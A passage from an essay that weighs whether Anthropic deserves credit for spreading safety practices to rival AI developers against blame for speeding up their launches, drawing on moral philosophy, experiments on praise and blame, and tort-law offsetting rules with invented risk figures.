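Anthropic's motives are probably more mixed than the shopkeeper's. Amodei writes in his November essay that the company has many times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

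A mixed motive need not cancel the credit. A doctor can want both to cure her patients and to earn a salary, and her patients still have reason to be grateful if she would have treated them well for less money. Likewise, a company can deserve credit if its moral reason would have been enough without the commercial one. Decisions that cost the company money are the best evidence of this, because a purely commercial company would have decided the other way.

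Judging credit for the *safety effect* also requires separating a company's motive for adopting a practice from its motive for wanting rivals to copy it. A company that cared only about recruiting would prefer to be the only one with a practice that attracts recruits. Amodei gives away part of this advantage when he tells rivals, through the people who turned them down, how to become more attractive employers. This is fairly good evidence that he wants the practice to spread.

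The commercial incentive reverses when a safety practice loses the company customers. Anthropic's strict biological filters can do this, so it would benefit commercially if rivals adopted equally strict ones, as it would from a law that imposed its existing costs on everybody else. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), an opinion piece on Amodei's September proposals, raises this suspicion by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them. The commercial benefit makes Anthropic's efforts to spread the costly practices, which may do the most for safety, weaker evidence of good intentions than its efforts to spread the attractive ones, but it doesn't make filters or laws a bad idea.

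### Doing what safety already requires

A good intention may not be enough for praise. Douven and colleagues note that people may deserve praise only when they do more than morality can legitimately demand of them. A restaurant, for example, deserves no praise for not poisoning its customers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that blocks such help is doing its duty, and one that plans for catastrophic risks is doing little more than that. On this view, most of the practices that rivals copied would earn no praise for anyone who merely followed them.

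Anthropic could deserve credit for leading rivals to adopt a practice, even if all of them should have adopted it anyway. A cook who washes his hands does only what he owes his customers, but he does more than his job requires if he spends his evenings persuading every other kitchen in the street to do the same.

Anthropic's case is more complicated because it gave its good influence on others as part of its reason for joining a dangerous industry. If building frontier models was permissible only because the company would make its rivals safer, then it owed the public that influence. A timber company allowed to fell a forest on condition that it replants earns little praise for replanting, though it may earn some for planting more than it promised. Nobody has specified the minimum influence on rivals that Anthropic would have owed. Someone who thinks Anthropic could permissibly have entered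 the industry without any such influence doesn't need a minimum, and can credit the company with all of the safety effect it caused and intended.

### Whether blame needs stronger proof

Defenders of the entrant have a good argument for the opposite asymmetry, that blame demands more than credit because it harms its target. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* entry observes that people feel misplaced blame as deeply unfair, partly because being blamed is unpleasant and harmful in a way that being praised isn't. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, builds a three-step argument about proof on this difference.

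1. People deserve the benefit of the doubt, so harming someone needs a stronger justification than benefiting someone.
2. Blaming people often harms them, and praising them often benefits them.
3. So every claim that supports a justification for blame must meet a higher standard than it would have to meet in a justification for praise.

Vilhauer thinks the standard probably rises with the harm, but he argues only about the two ends of the scale. Seriously harmful blame, such as brutal imprisonment or a permanent stigma, is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. Harmless praise is justified if someone could reasonably think that the person might have acted freely.

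His paper is about free will, which nobody in this dispute questions, but his third step applies to every claim used to justify blame, including the claim that Anthropic caused a rival to hurry. Symmetry of proof would then fail, since four anonymous sources and a provisional launch date might be enough to praise a company for influencing OpenAI but not to blame one for it. The argument deserves an answer because its reason for the difference is principled and would protect any company.

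Vilhauer's distinction between believing that someone is responsible and treating them as responsible answers part of the question. In his example, someone who thinks it might rain has reason enough to take an umbrella to the market, but needs to be far more confident of rain before refusing to help pay for a well in a village suffering from drought. The evidence for rain is the same in both cases, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Likewise, the evidence that Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's launch doesn't become weaker because the conclusion would embarrass Anthropic. Symmetry of proof still applies to deciding what happened, and Vilhauer's argument applies to what people do afterwards.

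How much proof blame needs depends on the form it takes. Vilhauer says that probably only a small minority of blame is serious in his sense. A blog post arguing that Anthropic made OpenAI hurry does little harm to a large company. A heavy fine would do more harm, and a public campaign against named employees could ruin lives, so both would need better evidence than the post.

The argument also relies on praise being harmless, unlike blame, but praise for Anthropic affects other people. Vilhauer recognises that praise can hurt third parties and make people content with mediocre efforts. If Anthropic wins recruits and customers with a reputation it doesn't deserve, some researchers who care about safety will choose the wrong employer, and the extra talent and revenue will help Anthropic build more powerful models sooner.

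Credit can also win political trust. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) reports that Amodei's call for slower progress coincided with preparations for a possible stock market listing. Officials who believe that Anthropic has made its rivals safer have more reason to take its advice about regulation, and investors who believe it may be more willing to buy its shares. If the belief is false, people who had no say bear some of the harm. By Vilhauer's reasoning, these possible harms raise the standard of evidence for credit too. A government would need better evidence to exempt a trusted company from inspections because of its good influence than a columnist would need to criticise the company.

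Someone assessing Anthropic can therefore estimate how likely each effect is once, and then ask how much certainty each use of that estimate requires. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic brought a rival's safety framework forward, and the same chance that it brought a rival's launch forward. A journalist could fairly write that each probably happened, and a researcher choosing an employer could give some weight to both. A regulator should require more certainty before fining Anthropic because of the launch or relaxing its supervision of the company because of the framework.

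### How people judge in fact

People's actual judgements seem at first to follow the mens rea asymmetry. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. The chairman learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the harm and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. Half the participants read a version in which the programme helps the environment instead, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

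Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about the help said he had *not* helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. Across both experiments, he reported an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, on scales from 0 to 6.

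Philosophers disagree about whether these answers reveal a mistake. Zardai thinks the moral judgements are rational, since the chairman acted voluntarily in both versions but never intended to help. Wagner (2014), in *Explaining the Knobe effect*, thinks people are right to blame the chairman for the harm and withhold praise for the benefit, but wrong about intention. In her view, both responses express the same disapproval of a man who ranks profit above the environment. People can't blame him for a benefit, so they show their disapproval by refusing him praise.

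Douven and colleagues tested a different explanation, that people judge the outcome and the attitude separately and then add the two judgements. Suppose people score a good outcome +3 and a bad one −3, and always deduct 2 points for indifference. The chairman who harms the environment scores −5, and the one who helps it scores +1. The final judgements are lopsided even though people gave equal weight to good and bad outcomes.

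To test this, the researchers recruited 292 people online. They analysed answers from 251, after excluding non-native speakers of English, people who admitted not answering seriously, incomplete responses, and the fastest and slowest 5 per cent. They used Knobe's story about the chairman and wrote two similar ones, about a mayor whose new bridge affects wildlife and a president whose dam affects irrigation in neighbouring countries. Each participant read one story with both the side effect and the indifference, another with only the side effect, and the third with only the indifference. In the version with only the side effect, nobody warned the decision-maker about it. Participants rated each decision-maker from −10, for the most blame, to +10, for the most praise.

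| What participants read | Harmful side effect | Beneficial side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect only | −1.58 | +5.34 |
| Indifference only, with the side effect unknown | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Sum of these two averages | −4.83 | +2.09 |
| Side effect and indifference together | −3.34 | +1.58 |

The additive model did reasonably well. Individual participants' ratings of the full story did not differ significantly from the sum of their other two ratings, and a second statistical test favoured no difference by a factor of 7.8. The sum predicted the full rating better than the outcome or the attitude did alone, but it accounted for only about half the variation. In the harmful version, the sum was noticeably harsher than the actual rating, so the model is an approximation. The stories were also not perfectly parallel, and all three concerned men in power who didn't care about a side effect.

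The figures for the side effect alone are the most surprising, because they contradict the mens rea asymmetry. If praise required intention, someone who unknowingly helped the environment would score about zero. But people praised him much more (5.34) than they blamed the person who unknowingly did harm (−1.58). Douven and colleagues suspect that good outcomes put people in a good mood, which biases them toward generous praise.

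Knobe's result doesn't show that people require an intention before they give praise, because they may credit the chairman for the benefit and then reduce that credit for his indifference. If so, news that rivals have become safer may lead people to praise whichever AI developer seems connected to the change, before asking whether that developer intended or even caused it.

The additive model also suggests that if the public believes a company cares about safety, that attitude may increase its credit for its rivals' frameworks and reduce its blame for their haste. This goes beyond the evidence from Douven and colleagues, who tested only indifferent people. Experiments by Joshua Shepherd, which Wagner describes, support only the part about credit. Shepherd added a chairman who wanted profit above all but was delighted to help the environment, and 62.5 per cent of people said he had helped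 intentionally, compared with 33.75 per cent when he didn't care. When the side effect was bad, however, a chairman who felt terrible about it was judged about the same as one who didn't care.

Shepherd asked about intention rather than praise or blame, so his results are indirect evidence about both. But they suggest that people are lenient about mixed motives when the outcome is good, and that regret does little to excuse a harm the agent chose to cause. People may therefore be more persuaded when an entrant says it welcomes its rivals' safety than when it says it regrets their speed.

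Knobe warned that ordinary usage doesn't settle what counts as intentional. The same is true of who deserves praise. These experiments can help identify the mistakes people are likely to make when judging Anthropic, but they can't determine the right standard for judging it.

### How companies explain their own results

An entrant's account of its influence also needs checking against how companies usually explain their results. Much of the research uses managers' letters to shareholders in annual reports. *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) found that managers tended to attribute good results to their own actions and bad ones to outside circumstances. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found the same general pattern in 208 annual reports from Singapore, published in 1985 and 1994.

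*Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) describes a dispute over whether managers do this to manage the impressions of investors and others. The main alternative explanation is that they sincerely misread the causes. Managers plan for success, so they can trace it back to their plans, while failure is unplanned and seems to come from outside. Tsang concluded that Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly support either explanation.

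An honest developer could easily overestimate its good influence on rivals and underestimate the bad. Anthropic planned for rivals to copy its safety practices, so its staff have reason to notice each new safety framework and remember what they did to encourage it. Nobody there planned for a rival to hurry, and most of the evidence that one did is inside that rival. Outsiders should therefore want independent evidence of both kinds of influence, whether or not they trust the company's motives.

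A company that accepts blame isn't necessarily more reliable. Salancik and Meindl (1984) examined the reasons chief executives gave shareholders over 18 years. Managers of firms with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable firms, and seemed reluctant to blame poor performance on events beyond their control. The researchers argued that these managers lacked real control and wanted to look as if they had it.

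This makes it harder to interpret Amodei's admission that being ahead also accelerates the field. In conceding this, he also reminds readers that Anthropic is ahead and that its decisions influence everyone else. Shareholder letters are about a firm's own profits rather than its rivals' conduct, so none of these studies shows that Anthropic has exaggerated anything. But they are a reason not to treat the admission as proof that Anthropic's claims to credit are equally candid.

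### Swapping the company and the outcome

A judge can look for bias in a verdict by changing one detail at a time. The check has four steps.

1. Write down the verdict on the real case and the reasons for it.
2. Change only the name of the company, and judge again.
3. Restore the name, turn the good outcome into a bad one of similar size, or the reverse, and judge a third time.
4. If the verdict has moved, find a relevant fact that explains the movement. If there isn't one, at least one of the verdicts needs to change.

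In September 2026, Amodei made a pledge on embedded evaluators and Altman matched it. If Altman had gone first, some people who admire Amodei's announcement might have dismissed Altman's as publicity before a stock market listing. They would need a reason other than the listing to judge the two differently, because both companies had filed to go public in June. OpenAI's narrow terms for its evaluators are relevant to how far it kept its promise, but they came two months later and couldn't have justified a different verdict in September.

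Critics should also imagine the companies' roles reversed. Suppose OpenAI had trained a chatbot and withheld it, and rumours had led Anthropic to rush out the first one. A critic who blames Anthropic for provoking OpenAI in the real case, but in this one would blame Anthropic for rushing and excuse OpenAI for provoking it, is probably judging the company rather than what it did.

Suppose Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for its rapid product releases. A few months later, those companies start releasing models sooner. Most people would probably hold Anthropic partly responsible, because it deliberately pressured its rivals. If so, they should also give it some credit when it successfully uses the same method to spread a safety practice.

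Now suppose the recruits mention their reasons without any prompting from Anthropic. If they praise its safety practices and rivals improve theirs, Anthropic earns little or no credit, because it did not try to produce that response. If they praise its rapid releases and rivals rush their own, Anthropic could still deserve blame, provided it expected this and carelessly did nothing to prevent it. The mens rea asymmetry explains why the verdicts differ, so a judge who accepts the asymmetry can keep both.

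The altered case is better judged by someone who hasn't seen the original. Before their main experiment, Douven and colleagues ran a trial in which the same people rated the outcome, the attitude and the whole story together. The usual gap between praise and blame disappeared, and the researchers worried that each answer was influencing the next. A judge who considers the real and altered cases in one sitting could likewise make the verdicts match just to seem consistent.

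## Can the good effect be set against the bad one?

The entrant's best defence is to accept responsibility for both effects. It can admit that it made rivals hurry but argue that it also made them safer, by enough to leave the world less dangerous than it would be without the company. The entrant then denies only that causing the hurry was wrong, much as a surgeon can admit to removing a leg without admitting to doing wrong. This defence could succeed even if an entrant could never escape responsibility by pointing out that its rivals chose freely.

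Anthropic was founded on an idea of this kind. Amodei writes that by building AI carefully, the company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds. He doesn't say in that passage what he thinks the odds are with Anthropic or would have been without it.

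*Netting* means weighing the safety effect against the speed effect and judging the entrant by the balance. This requires adding up both effects honestly and making a sensible comparison. Even then, the people the entrant put at risk may say that a good total does not answer their complaint.

### Working out the balance

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without the entrant there would be a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. The entrant's influence on rivals' safety multiplies that chance by 0.8, and its influence on their speed multiplies it by 1.3. With the entrant, the chance is 10 × 0.8 × 1.3, or 10.4 per cent, so the entrant has slightly raised the risk.

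The good and bad effects would cancel out if the speed effect were 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Cancelling a 20 per cent cut takes a 25 per cent rise, since the rise starts from a smaller number.

If the entrant leaves out the speed effect because rivals chose to hurry, but keeps the safety effect, which rivals also chose, it reports a chance of 8 per cent. This makes a harm of 0.4 percentage points look like a benefit of 2 points.

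A judge might instead think that rivals' choices reduce the entrant's responsibility without removing it, and count half of each effect. Half of a multiplier is its square root, since applying that twice gives the whole effect. The result is about 10.2 per cent, which is still a harm but a smaller one. Halving the percentages is less reliable because it can make a small net benefit look like a harm. With a speed effect of 1.24, for example, the full effects give a chance of 9.92 per cent, but cutting the 20 per cent reduction to 10 and the 24 per cent rise to 12 would give 10.08 per cent.

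| What the judge counts | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects in full | 10 × 0.8 × 1.3 | 10.4% |
| The safety effect only | 10 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Half of each effect | 10 × 0.894 × 1.140 | 10.2% |
| All of the safety effect and four-fifths of the speed effect | 10 × 0.8 × 1.234 | 9.9% |

Even the small discount in the last row turns the harm into a benefit. A judge could fairly apply one, for example because OpenAI needed little provoking to launch ChatGPT, which may reduce Anthropic's share of the blame. But people in the example face a 10.4 per cent chance of catastrophe however the judge divides the blame, so an entrant that claims to have lowered the total risk has to count both effects in full.

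Nobody can yet put real numbers into this calculation for Anthropic, because the evidence about its rivals covers launch dates and documents, not the chance of disaster. Suppose someone is confident that the safety effect multiplies a 10 per cent risk by 0.8, but thinks the speed effect could multiply it by anywhere from 1.1 to 1.4. The resulting risk is between 8.8 and 11.2 per cent, so they can't tell whether the entrant helped.

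This uncertainty doesn't make the entrant reckless. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, a philosophy paper about offsetting greenhouse gas emissions, Barry and Cullity argue that recklessness depends on the evidence an agent should have been aware of, not on what an all-knowing observer could have predicted. An entrant that estimated both effects carefully and got them wrong may therefore be blameless, while one that never tried to estimate the speed effect isn't excused by a good outcome.

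### Leading, following and staying out

Amodei compares the world as it is with a world without Anthropic. But a company that exists can still choose whether to lead the industry or stay a little behind.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that an entrant at the front has a safety effect of 0.8 and a speed effect of 1.2. The chance of catastrophe falls from 10 per cent to 9.6 per cent. If the entrant followed the leaders instead, rivals would copy it less but also hurry less, with effects of 0.85 and 1.1, and the chance would be 9.35 per cent. Either way the chance is lower than if the entrant stayed out, so a leader could truthfully say that the world is safer because it exists, even though the world would be safer still if it had followed.

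Following is a real option if the race to the top still works from behind, as Amodei's November footnote allows. If it works far better at the frontier, as he claimed in October, that would favour leading. If a follower's safety effect were only 0.95, its total would be 10 × 0.95 × 1.1, or 10.45 per cent, which is worse than staying out. The choice depends on how quickly a company's influence over safety fades as it falls behind, compared with how quickly the pressure it puts on rivals to hurry fades.

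The examples so far leave out the entrant's own models, which could cause a disaster even if no rival reacted to them. Suppose these models add 0.5 percentage points of risk if the entrant leads, and 0.2 if it follows with weaker models.

| The entrant's choice | Risk from rivals | Risk from its own models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 10% | None | 10% |
| Follows | 9.35% | 0.2 points | 9.55% |
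| Leads | 9.6% | 0.5 points | 10.1% |

With these figures, leading is worse than staying out, even though the leader's influence on rivals is good overall. The entrant's models could also reduce risk. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, and a customer who switches to a safer model stops using a more dangerous one. A proper account has to include these effects too, separately from the effects on rivals.

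People who judge acts purely by their results have reason to compare an act with the best alternative. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson consider a traveller who flies to Thailand for a holiday and pays for enough trees to absorb her share of the emissions. She could have paid for the trees and stayed at home, so the flight still leaves the world worse than she could have made it. They make an exception for someone who can get the means to do good only by doing the harm, which they would call choosing the lesser evil.

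An entrant's good influence falls partly under this exception. The entrant could publish safety research and campaign for laws without building a frontier model, so the influence it has in those ways can't help to justify competing. Winning recruits from OpenAI, and telling OpenAI why they moved, can help to justify it, because an entrant could hardly do that without being a serious competitor.

A company might add that its investors would never pay for safety research unless it led the field. John and colleagues discuss a similar excuse. A miser knows that he will give to charity only if he first does something bad enough to make him feel guilty. Some philosophers, known as actualists, think he should take his future meanness as given, in which case the bad act may be permissible. Most people would tell him to donate without doing the bad act. Investors are a firmer constraint than a person's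 own character, but a company chooses its investors and makes promises to them, so it can't treat their demands as entirely outside its control.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

Someone can do serious wrong even if the total effect of their actions is good. In another example from John and colleagues, Marvin enjoys arson and burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then donates enough to fire safety to prevent at least as many deaths elsewhere. His actions haven't raised the total number of deaths, but he has plainly acted wrongly, and the family can't be expected to care that strangers are safer.

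The entrant can reply that its two effects fall on the same people. Barry and Cullity illustrate why this matters with boats that discharge a toxin into a river, where it might poison people downstream. Meg goes boating and runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as her boat adds. Greg also removes as much as he adds, but from a different river. Everyone downstream of Meg faces the same danger as if she had stayed at home. Greg has put one town at greater risk to make another safer, and it is hard to see how he could justify that to the first town.

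Barry and Cullity conclude that an act imposes no risk if it leaves everyone's prospects unchanged, even when it affects who gets hurt. They compare such an act to shaking a bag of numbered balls just before a lottery that will harm whoever's number comes out. Shaking the bag will probably change who is harmed, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of being harmed.

An AI catastrophe that threatened everyone would put the entrant in Meg's position. If following lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9.55 per cent, it does so for each person, so nobody can complain that the entrant protected others at their expense. Smaller harms are more like Greg's two rivers. A rushed model might help criminals attack a hospital's computers, while a rival's better biological filters protect people in another country. Telling the hospital's patients that total harm has fallen would not be enough to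 justify the harm to them.

If the two effects happen at different times, the people who lose may also not be the people who gain. Barry and Cullity admit that people usually emit first and pay for offsets later, but they think the delay matters little for carbon, which stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. They estimate that a lifetime of emissions takes about six months of life from other people in total, and that offsetting each year's emissions a year late reduces this to about four hours.

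AI developers replace their models much faster than carbon leaves the atmosphere. OpenAI's first safety framework came 13 months after ChatGPT. If Anthropic hastened both, people lived with the speed effect for more than a year before the framework could start to offset it. The models of that time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the gap may have done little harm. In 2026, the same gap would span several much more capable models. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) raises this problem of delay as an objection to the philosopher Elson, who sees no injustice in offsetting that shifts risks without increasing them.

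### Risks that pass through other people

John and colleagues deny that an act is permissible just because it leaves everyone's overall risk unchanged. They describe Carolina, a mercenary who fires several rounds almost straight up so that they will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She can't tell who will put it on, and it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. She has still acted wrongly, and the people her bullets hit could rightly object.

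Byrne argues in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die* that a person can raise the risk that someone will die without raising the risk that she herself will kill them. This distinction explains what is wrong in such cases. In his main example, a gunslinger is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for a six-chamber one, which raises Ben's chance of death from one-half to two-thirds. She then steals a bullet, which brings it back to one-half. Ben dies anyway. Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged Ben, because his risk was no higher than if she had stayed away.

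He contrasts this with a case in which Annie fires a bullet into the air and prevents someone else from firing one. Her bullet kills Ben. The risk to Ben was again no higher overall, but Annie has killed him, and she would have wronged him even if she had prevented four other people from firing.

Byrne tentatively compares risk of the first kind to money in a bank account. If someone pays in $1,000 and later takes out $1,000, it makes no sense to ask which dollars were hers, and nobody can say that she made the account's owner richer. One killing can't be exchanged for another in this way, because each remains a fact about who killed whom.

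On this view, the entrant can set the safety effect against the speed effect because both work through rivals, who build and release their own models, just as the gunslinger pulls his own trigger. It can't set the safety effect against harm from its own models. If someone used Claude to make a weapon, Anthropic couldn't answer the victims by pointing to the safety frameworks it had inspired. Even if the user's choice stood between Anthropic and the deaths, as the gunslinger's choice stood between Annie and Ben's death, better frameworks at OpenAI would not have made Claude any less dangerous.

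That last point follows from Byrne's view that good and bad influences offset each other only if both come before the risk has played out. In his example, two gunslingers threaten Ben. Annie removes two of the first gunslinger's bullets, and he fires at Ben and misses. Later she swaps the second gunslinger's revolver for a more dangerous one, and he shoots Ben dead. Ben's chance of surviving the day was one in four with or without her. Byrne still thinks she wronged him, because the first risk had already passed when she raised the second.

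An entrant therefore can't save up credit. If it made OpenAI's 2024 models safer and nobody came to harm from them, that danger is over, and the improvement can't excuse making OpenAI's 2027 models riskier. The entrant can count a safety practice that OpenAI still uses in 2027. Similarly, making Google more careful offsets making OpenAI more hasty only to the extent that both effects change the chance of the same disaster.

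Byrne's distinction is hard to apply in some cases, as he acknowledges. He thinks Annie would be a killer if she slipped a live round among a gunslinger's blanks, because she would have created a new danger rather than increasing an existing one. OpenAI and Google were already building large models before Anthropic existed, so its competition probably increased an existing danger. An entrant whose published research gave rivals a dangerous capability that none of them had been close to developing would look more like Annie with the live round.

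John and colleagues also give a general argument against offsetting harm to some people by helping others. If someone can offset a minor wrong this way, it seems arbitrary to deny that a larger benefit could offset a slightly worse wrong, and so on up to Marvin's arson. Anyone who allows offsetting must therefore either allow it for arson or name an exact point where it stops. John and colleagues would rather reject it altogether.

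Byrne could answer that killing can't be offset because of the kind of act it is, not because of how great a wrong it is. That limit seems less arbitrary than one set at an exact amount of harm, though it still leaves hard cases near the line. The argument is also weaker against an entrant that lowers everyone's risk of a catastrophe than against Marvin, who knows whom he is burning and saves different people.

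### Credit for stopping someone else

The most serious objection to the entrant's setting its good effect against its bad one comes from philosophers who accept some offsetting. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with one that reduces risk by the same amount. They find that this works only in some cases. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, describes their tests using a boater, A, whose trip would release 100 units of toxin into a river.

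1. *A extracts 100 units while he is boating.* The people downstream are no worse off than if he had done neither, so his conduct is permissible.
2. *The town has already paid A to extract 100 units.* His extraction can't excuse the boat trip, because he owed it anyway.
3. *A pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units, then goes himself.* Barry and Cullity think A gets no credit for stopping Ned, so his own trip is impermissible.

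The rule in the second case prevents an entrant from counting safety work it already owes, such as legally required disclosures. The rule in the third case is much more damaging, because the safety effect consists entirely of changing what rivals do. Barry and Cullity would apply it even to someone who gives other people cleaner cooking stoves to make up for his own emissions, and publishing a safety technique for rivals to adopt is a lot like that.

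In the example of leading and following, the follower's good influence reduces rivals' risk from 10 to 8.5 per cent, and the competition it adds then raises that risk to 9.35 per cent. If an entrant gets no credit for making rivals safer, its total must be compared with 8.5 per cent instead of 10, so it appears to have added 0.85 percentage points plus the risk from its own models. Under this method, no safety effect, however large, could justify the speed effect.

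Berkey thinks the rule goes too far. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, A has $100 to spend, extracting toxin costs $1 a unit, and Ned will cancel his boating trip for $50. If A spends everything on extraction, he and Ned both go boating and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If A pays Ned to cancel and spends the other $50 on extraction, the river ends up with 1,050. The townspeople would prefer the second plan, but Barry and Cullity's rule allows only the first.

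Berkey proposes that A must spend at least as much as it would cost to extract all his own toxin, and must spend it in whatever way most reduces the total risk. The idea is that other people's bad intentions shouldn't make it easier or cheaper for anyone to do something dangerous. If nobody could extract the toxin, A would have no right to go boating, even if he had stopped Ned.

Berkey's principle bears on the premise of Anthropic's founders that powerful AI was coming anyway. Under it, even if the entrant's rivals are careless, the entrant has to spend as much on safety as it would owe if they were all careful, for example on safeguards for its own models and on defences against attacks that use AI. Nobody knows how to remove all the risk that a frontier model creates, so someone who takes the principle strictly might conclude that no company may build one.

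But the principle has an exception that helps the entrant's case. Berkey accepts that a bystander may harm an attacker to save the victim, even though the attacker's bad intention makes this permissible. The harm is justified by the victim's interest, not the bystander's. When a boater replaces Ned's trip with his own, the boater benefits only himself. An entrant whose presence actually lowers everyone's risk can say that it acted for the people in danger, who would want it to enter.

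This is a good answer only for conduct that the people in danger would want from the entrant. They would choose an entrant that follows, with a risk of 9.55 per cent, over no entrant, with a risk of 10 per cent. They would not choose an entrant that leads if that raised the risk to 10.1 per cent, and leading would then look more like the boat trip. The entrant could still argue that leading brings other benefits that Amodei values, such as earlier medical treatments or a lead over authoritarian states. Those benefits may justify some extra risk, but the entrant would then have given up the claim that leading makes the world safer.

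Even if the total risk is lower, it may be better not to impose the risk in the first place. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that the net result is not the only thing that matters morally, so people should avoid emissions where they can and offset the rest. By the same reasoning, an entrant that can achieve the same safety effect while provoking rivals less should do so, whether or not it already lowers the total risk.

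### How courts treat harms and benefits

Courts regularly make people pay for harm, but they seldom let anyone charge for a benefit that nobody asked for. Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, gives the example of a landowner who could put up a building for 15 that would be worth 10 to him and another 10 to his neighbours. Although the building is worth more than it costs, the owner doesn't build it, because each neighbour has a reason to enjoy it for free rather than contribute. If he had wrongfully damaged their property, they could have made him pay.

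The law does sometimes let people claim payment for benefits they provide. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge a fee, and a co-owner who repairs a shared property may recover part of the cost from the other owners. *Negative Liability* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2009) finds that lawmakers otherwise reward benefits in various ways, often indirectly, and that there is no general rule for benefits like the one for harm.

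Like the landowner's building, safer AI benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. Under the ordinary legal rule, an entrant would therefore pay for any harm it wrongfully caused and receive nothing for making rivals safer. The reasons behind that rule don't support counting only the bad effect, although critics might take the rule itself as support for doing so.

Porat thinks the difference comes from how hard it would be for people to reach agreements. If a driver needed the consent of everyone he might injure, any one of them could keep him off the road. Courts avoid this by letting people take some risks without consent and making them pay for the harm that results. Nobody has a similar power to block a benefit. Without liability, people who cause harm would also have no reason to hold back. These reasons concern only who should pay, and the neighbours could still be grateful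 for a building that no court would make them pay for. Porat would make them pay in some cases, and Cooter and Porat argue in *Torts and Restitution* (2019) that the economic reasons for making people bear the costs of harm they cause also support paying them for benefits they create.

The rules on damages are closer to the question of whether a good effect can be set against a bad one. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, quote the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, under which a court should reduce damages, where this is fair, if the wrongful act also benefited the same interest that it harmed. A surgeon who operates on a patient's eye without consent and blinds it can seek to reduce the damages by showing that the patient would otherwise have lost the sight of the other eye. But a defendant who flooded someone's land could not deduct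 what the owner earned by selling the ice that formed there.

The safety effect and the speed effect both change people's chances of surviving an AI catastrophe, so they concern the same interest of the same people, which favours the entrant under this rule. Porat and Posner would also exclude lucky benefits. If a careless driver injures a woman on her way to the airport and she misses a plane that later crashes, he can't deduct the value of her life from the damages he owes, because the collision could just as easily have made her miss a safe flight and catch the doomed one. Anthropic could probably meet this condition, since it set out to make rivals safer and had some reason to expect success.

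Benefits to other people count for much less. Porat and Posner imagine a driver who rushes a passenger with a heart attack to hospital and badly injures a pedestrian on the way. No legal rule lets him subtract the value of saving the passenger's life from the damages he owes the pedestrian. Yet a court may consider the benefit to others when it decides whether he was negligent. In *Cooley* (1940), a New Hampshire court held that a telephone company was not negligent when a loud noise on the line injured a customer, because the noise resulted from precautions that protected bystanders from electrocution. If the court had found negligence, it would probably have ignored the benefit to bystanders when setting damages.

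Porat and Posner object to this sudden change, but it fits the moral difference between justifying a decision and answering to a victim. An entrant can point to the balance of its good and bad effects to show that entering the industry was reasonable. But if it does something careless, such as releasing a model without proper tests, it can't tell the people who were hurt that its good influence on rivals has already made up for the harm.

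Porat's *Offsetting Risks* (2007) would reduce damages to account for the risk a person avoided, even after a court has found him negligent. Suppose one course of action carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 5,000, and another a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 4,000. Someone carelessly chooses the first, and the loss occurs. Courts would make him pay all 5,000. But the expected loss was 500 from the careless choice and 400 from the careful one, so the carelessness added only 100, a fifth of the total. Porat would therefore make him pay a fifth of the loss, or 1,000.

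The same method would reduce the blame on an entrant that carelessly chose to lead when it should have followed. Leaving aside its own models, the extra pressure on rivals to hurry would by itself have raised the risk from 9.35 to 10.2 per cent, but its extra influence on their safety lowered the risk to 9.6 per cent. The entrant would be blamed for a net increase of 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.85, or about 30 per cent as much.

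Coleman disagrees with Porat's approach. In *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, a reply to another article in which Porat found similar faults in negligence law, Coleman argues that the law has its own standard for how its parts should fit together, and that Porat's examples reveal no real problem. Their disagreement is about how much a careless person should pay, so it does not change the comparison in Porat's example, which is with what a careful person would have done. For an entrant that could safely have followed, the comparison is with the risk if it had followed, even if the risk would have been higher without the company.

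## What accepting both effects would require of the developer

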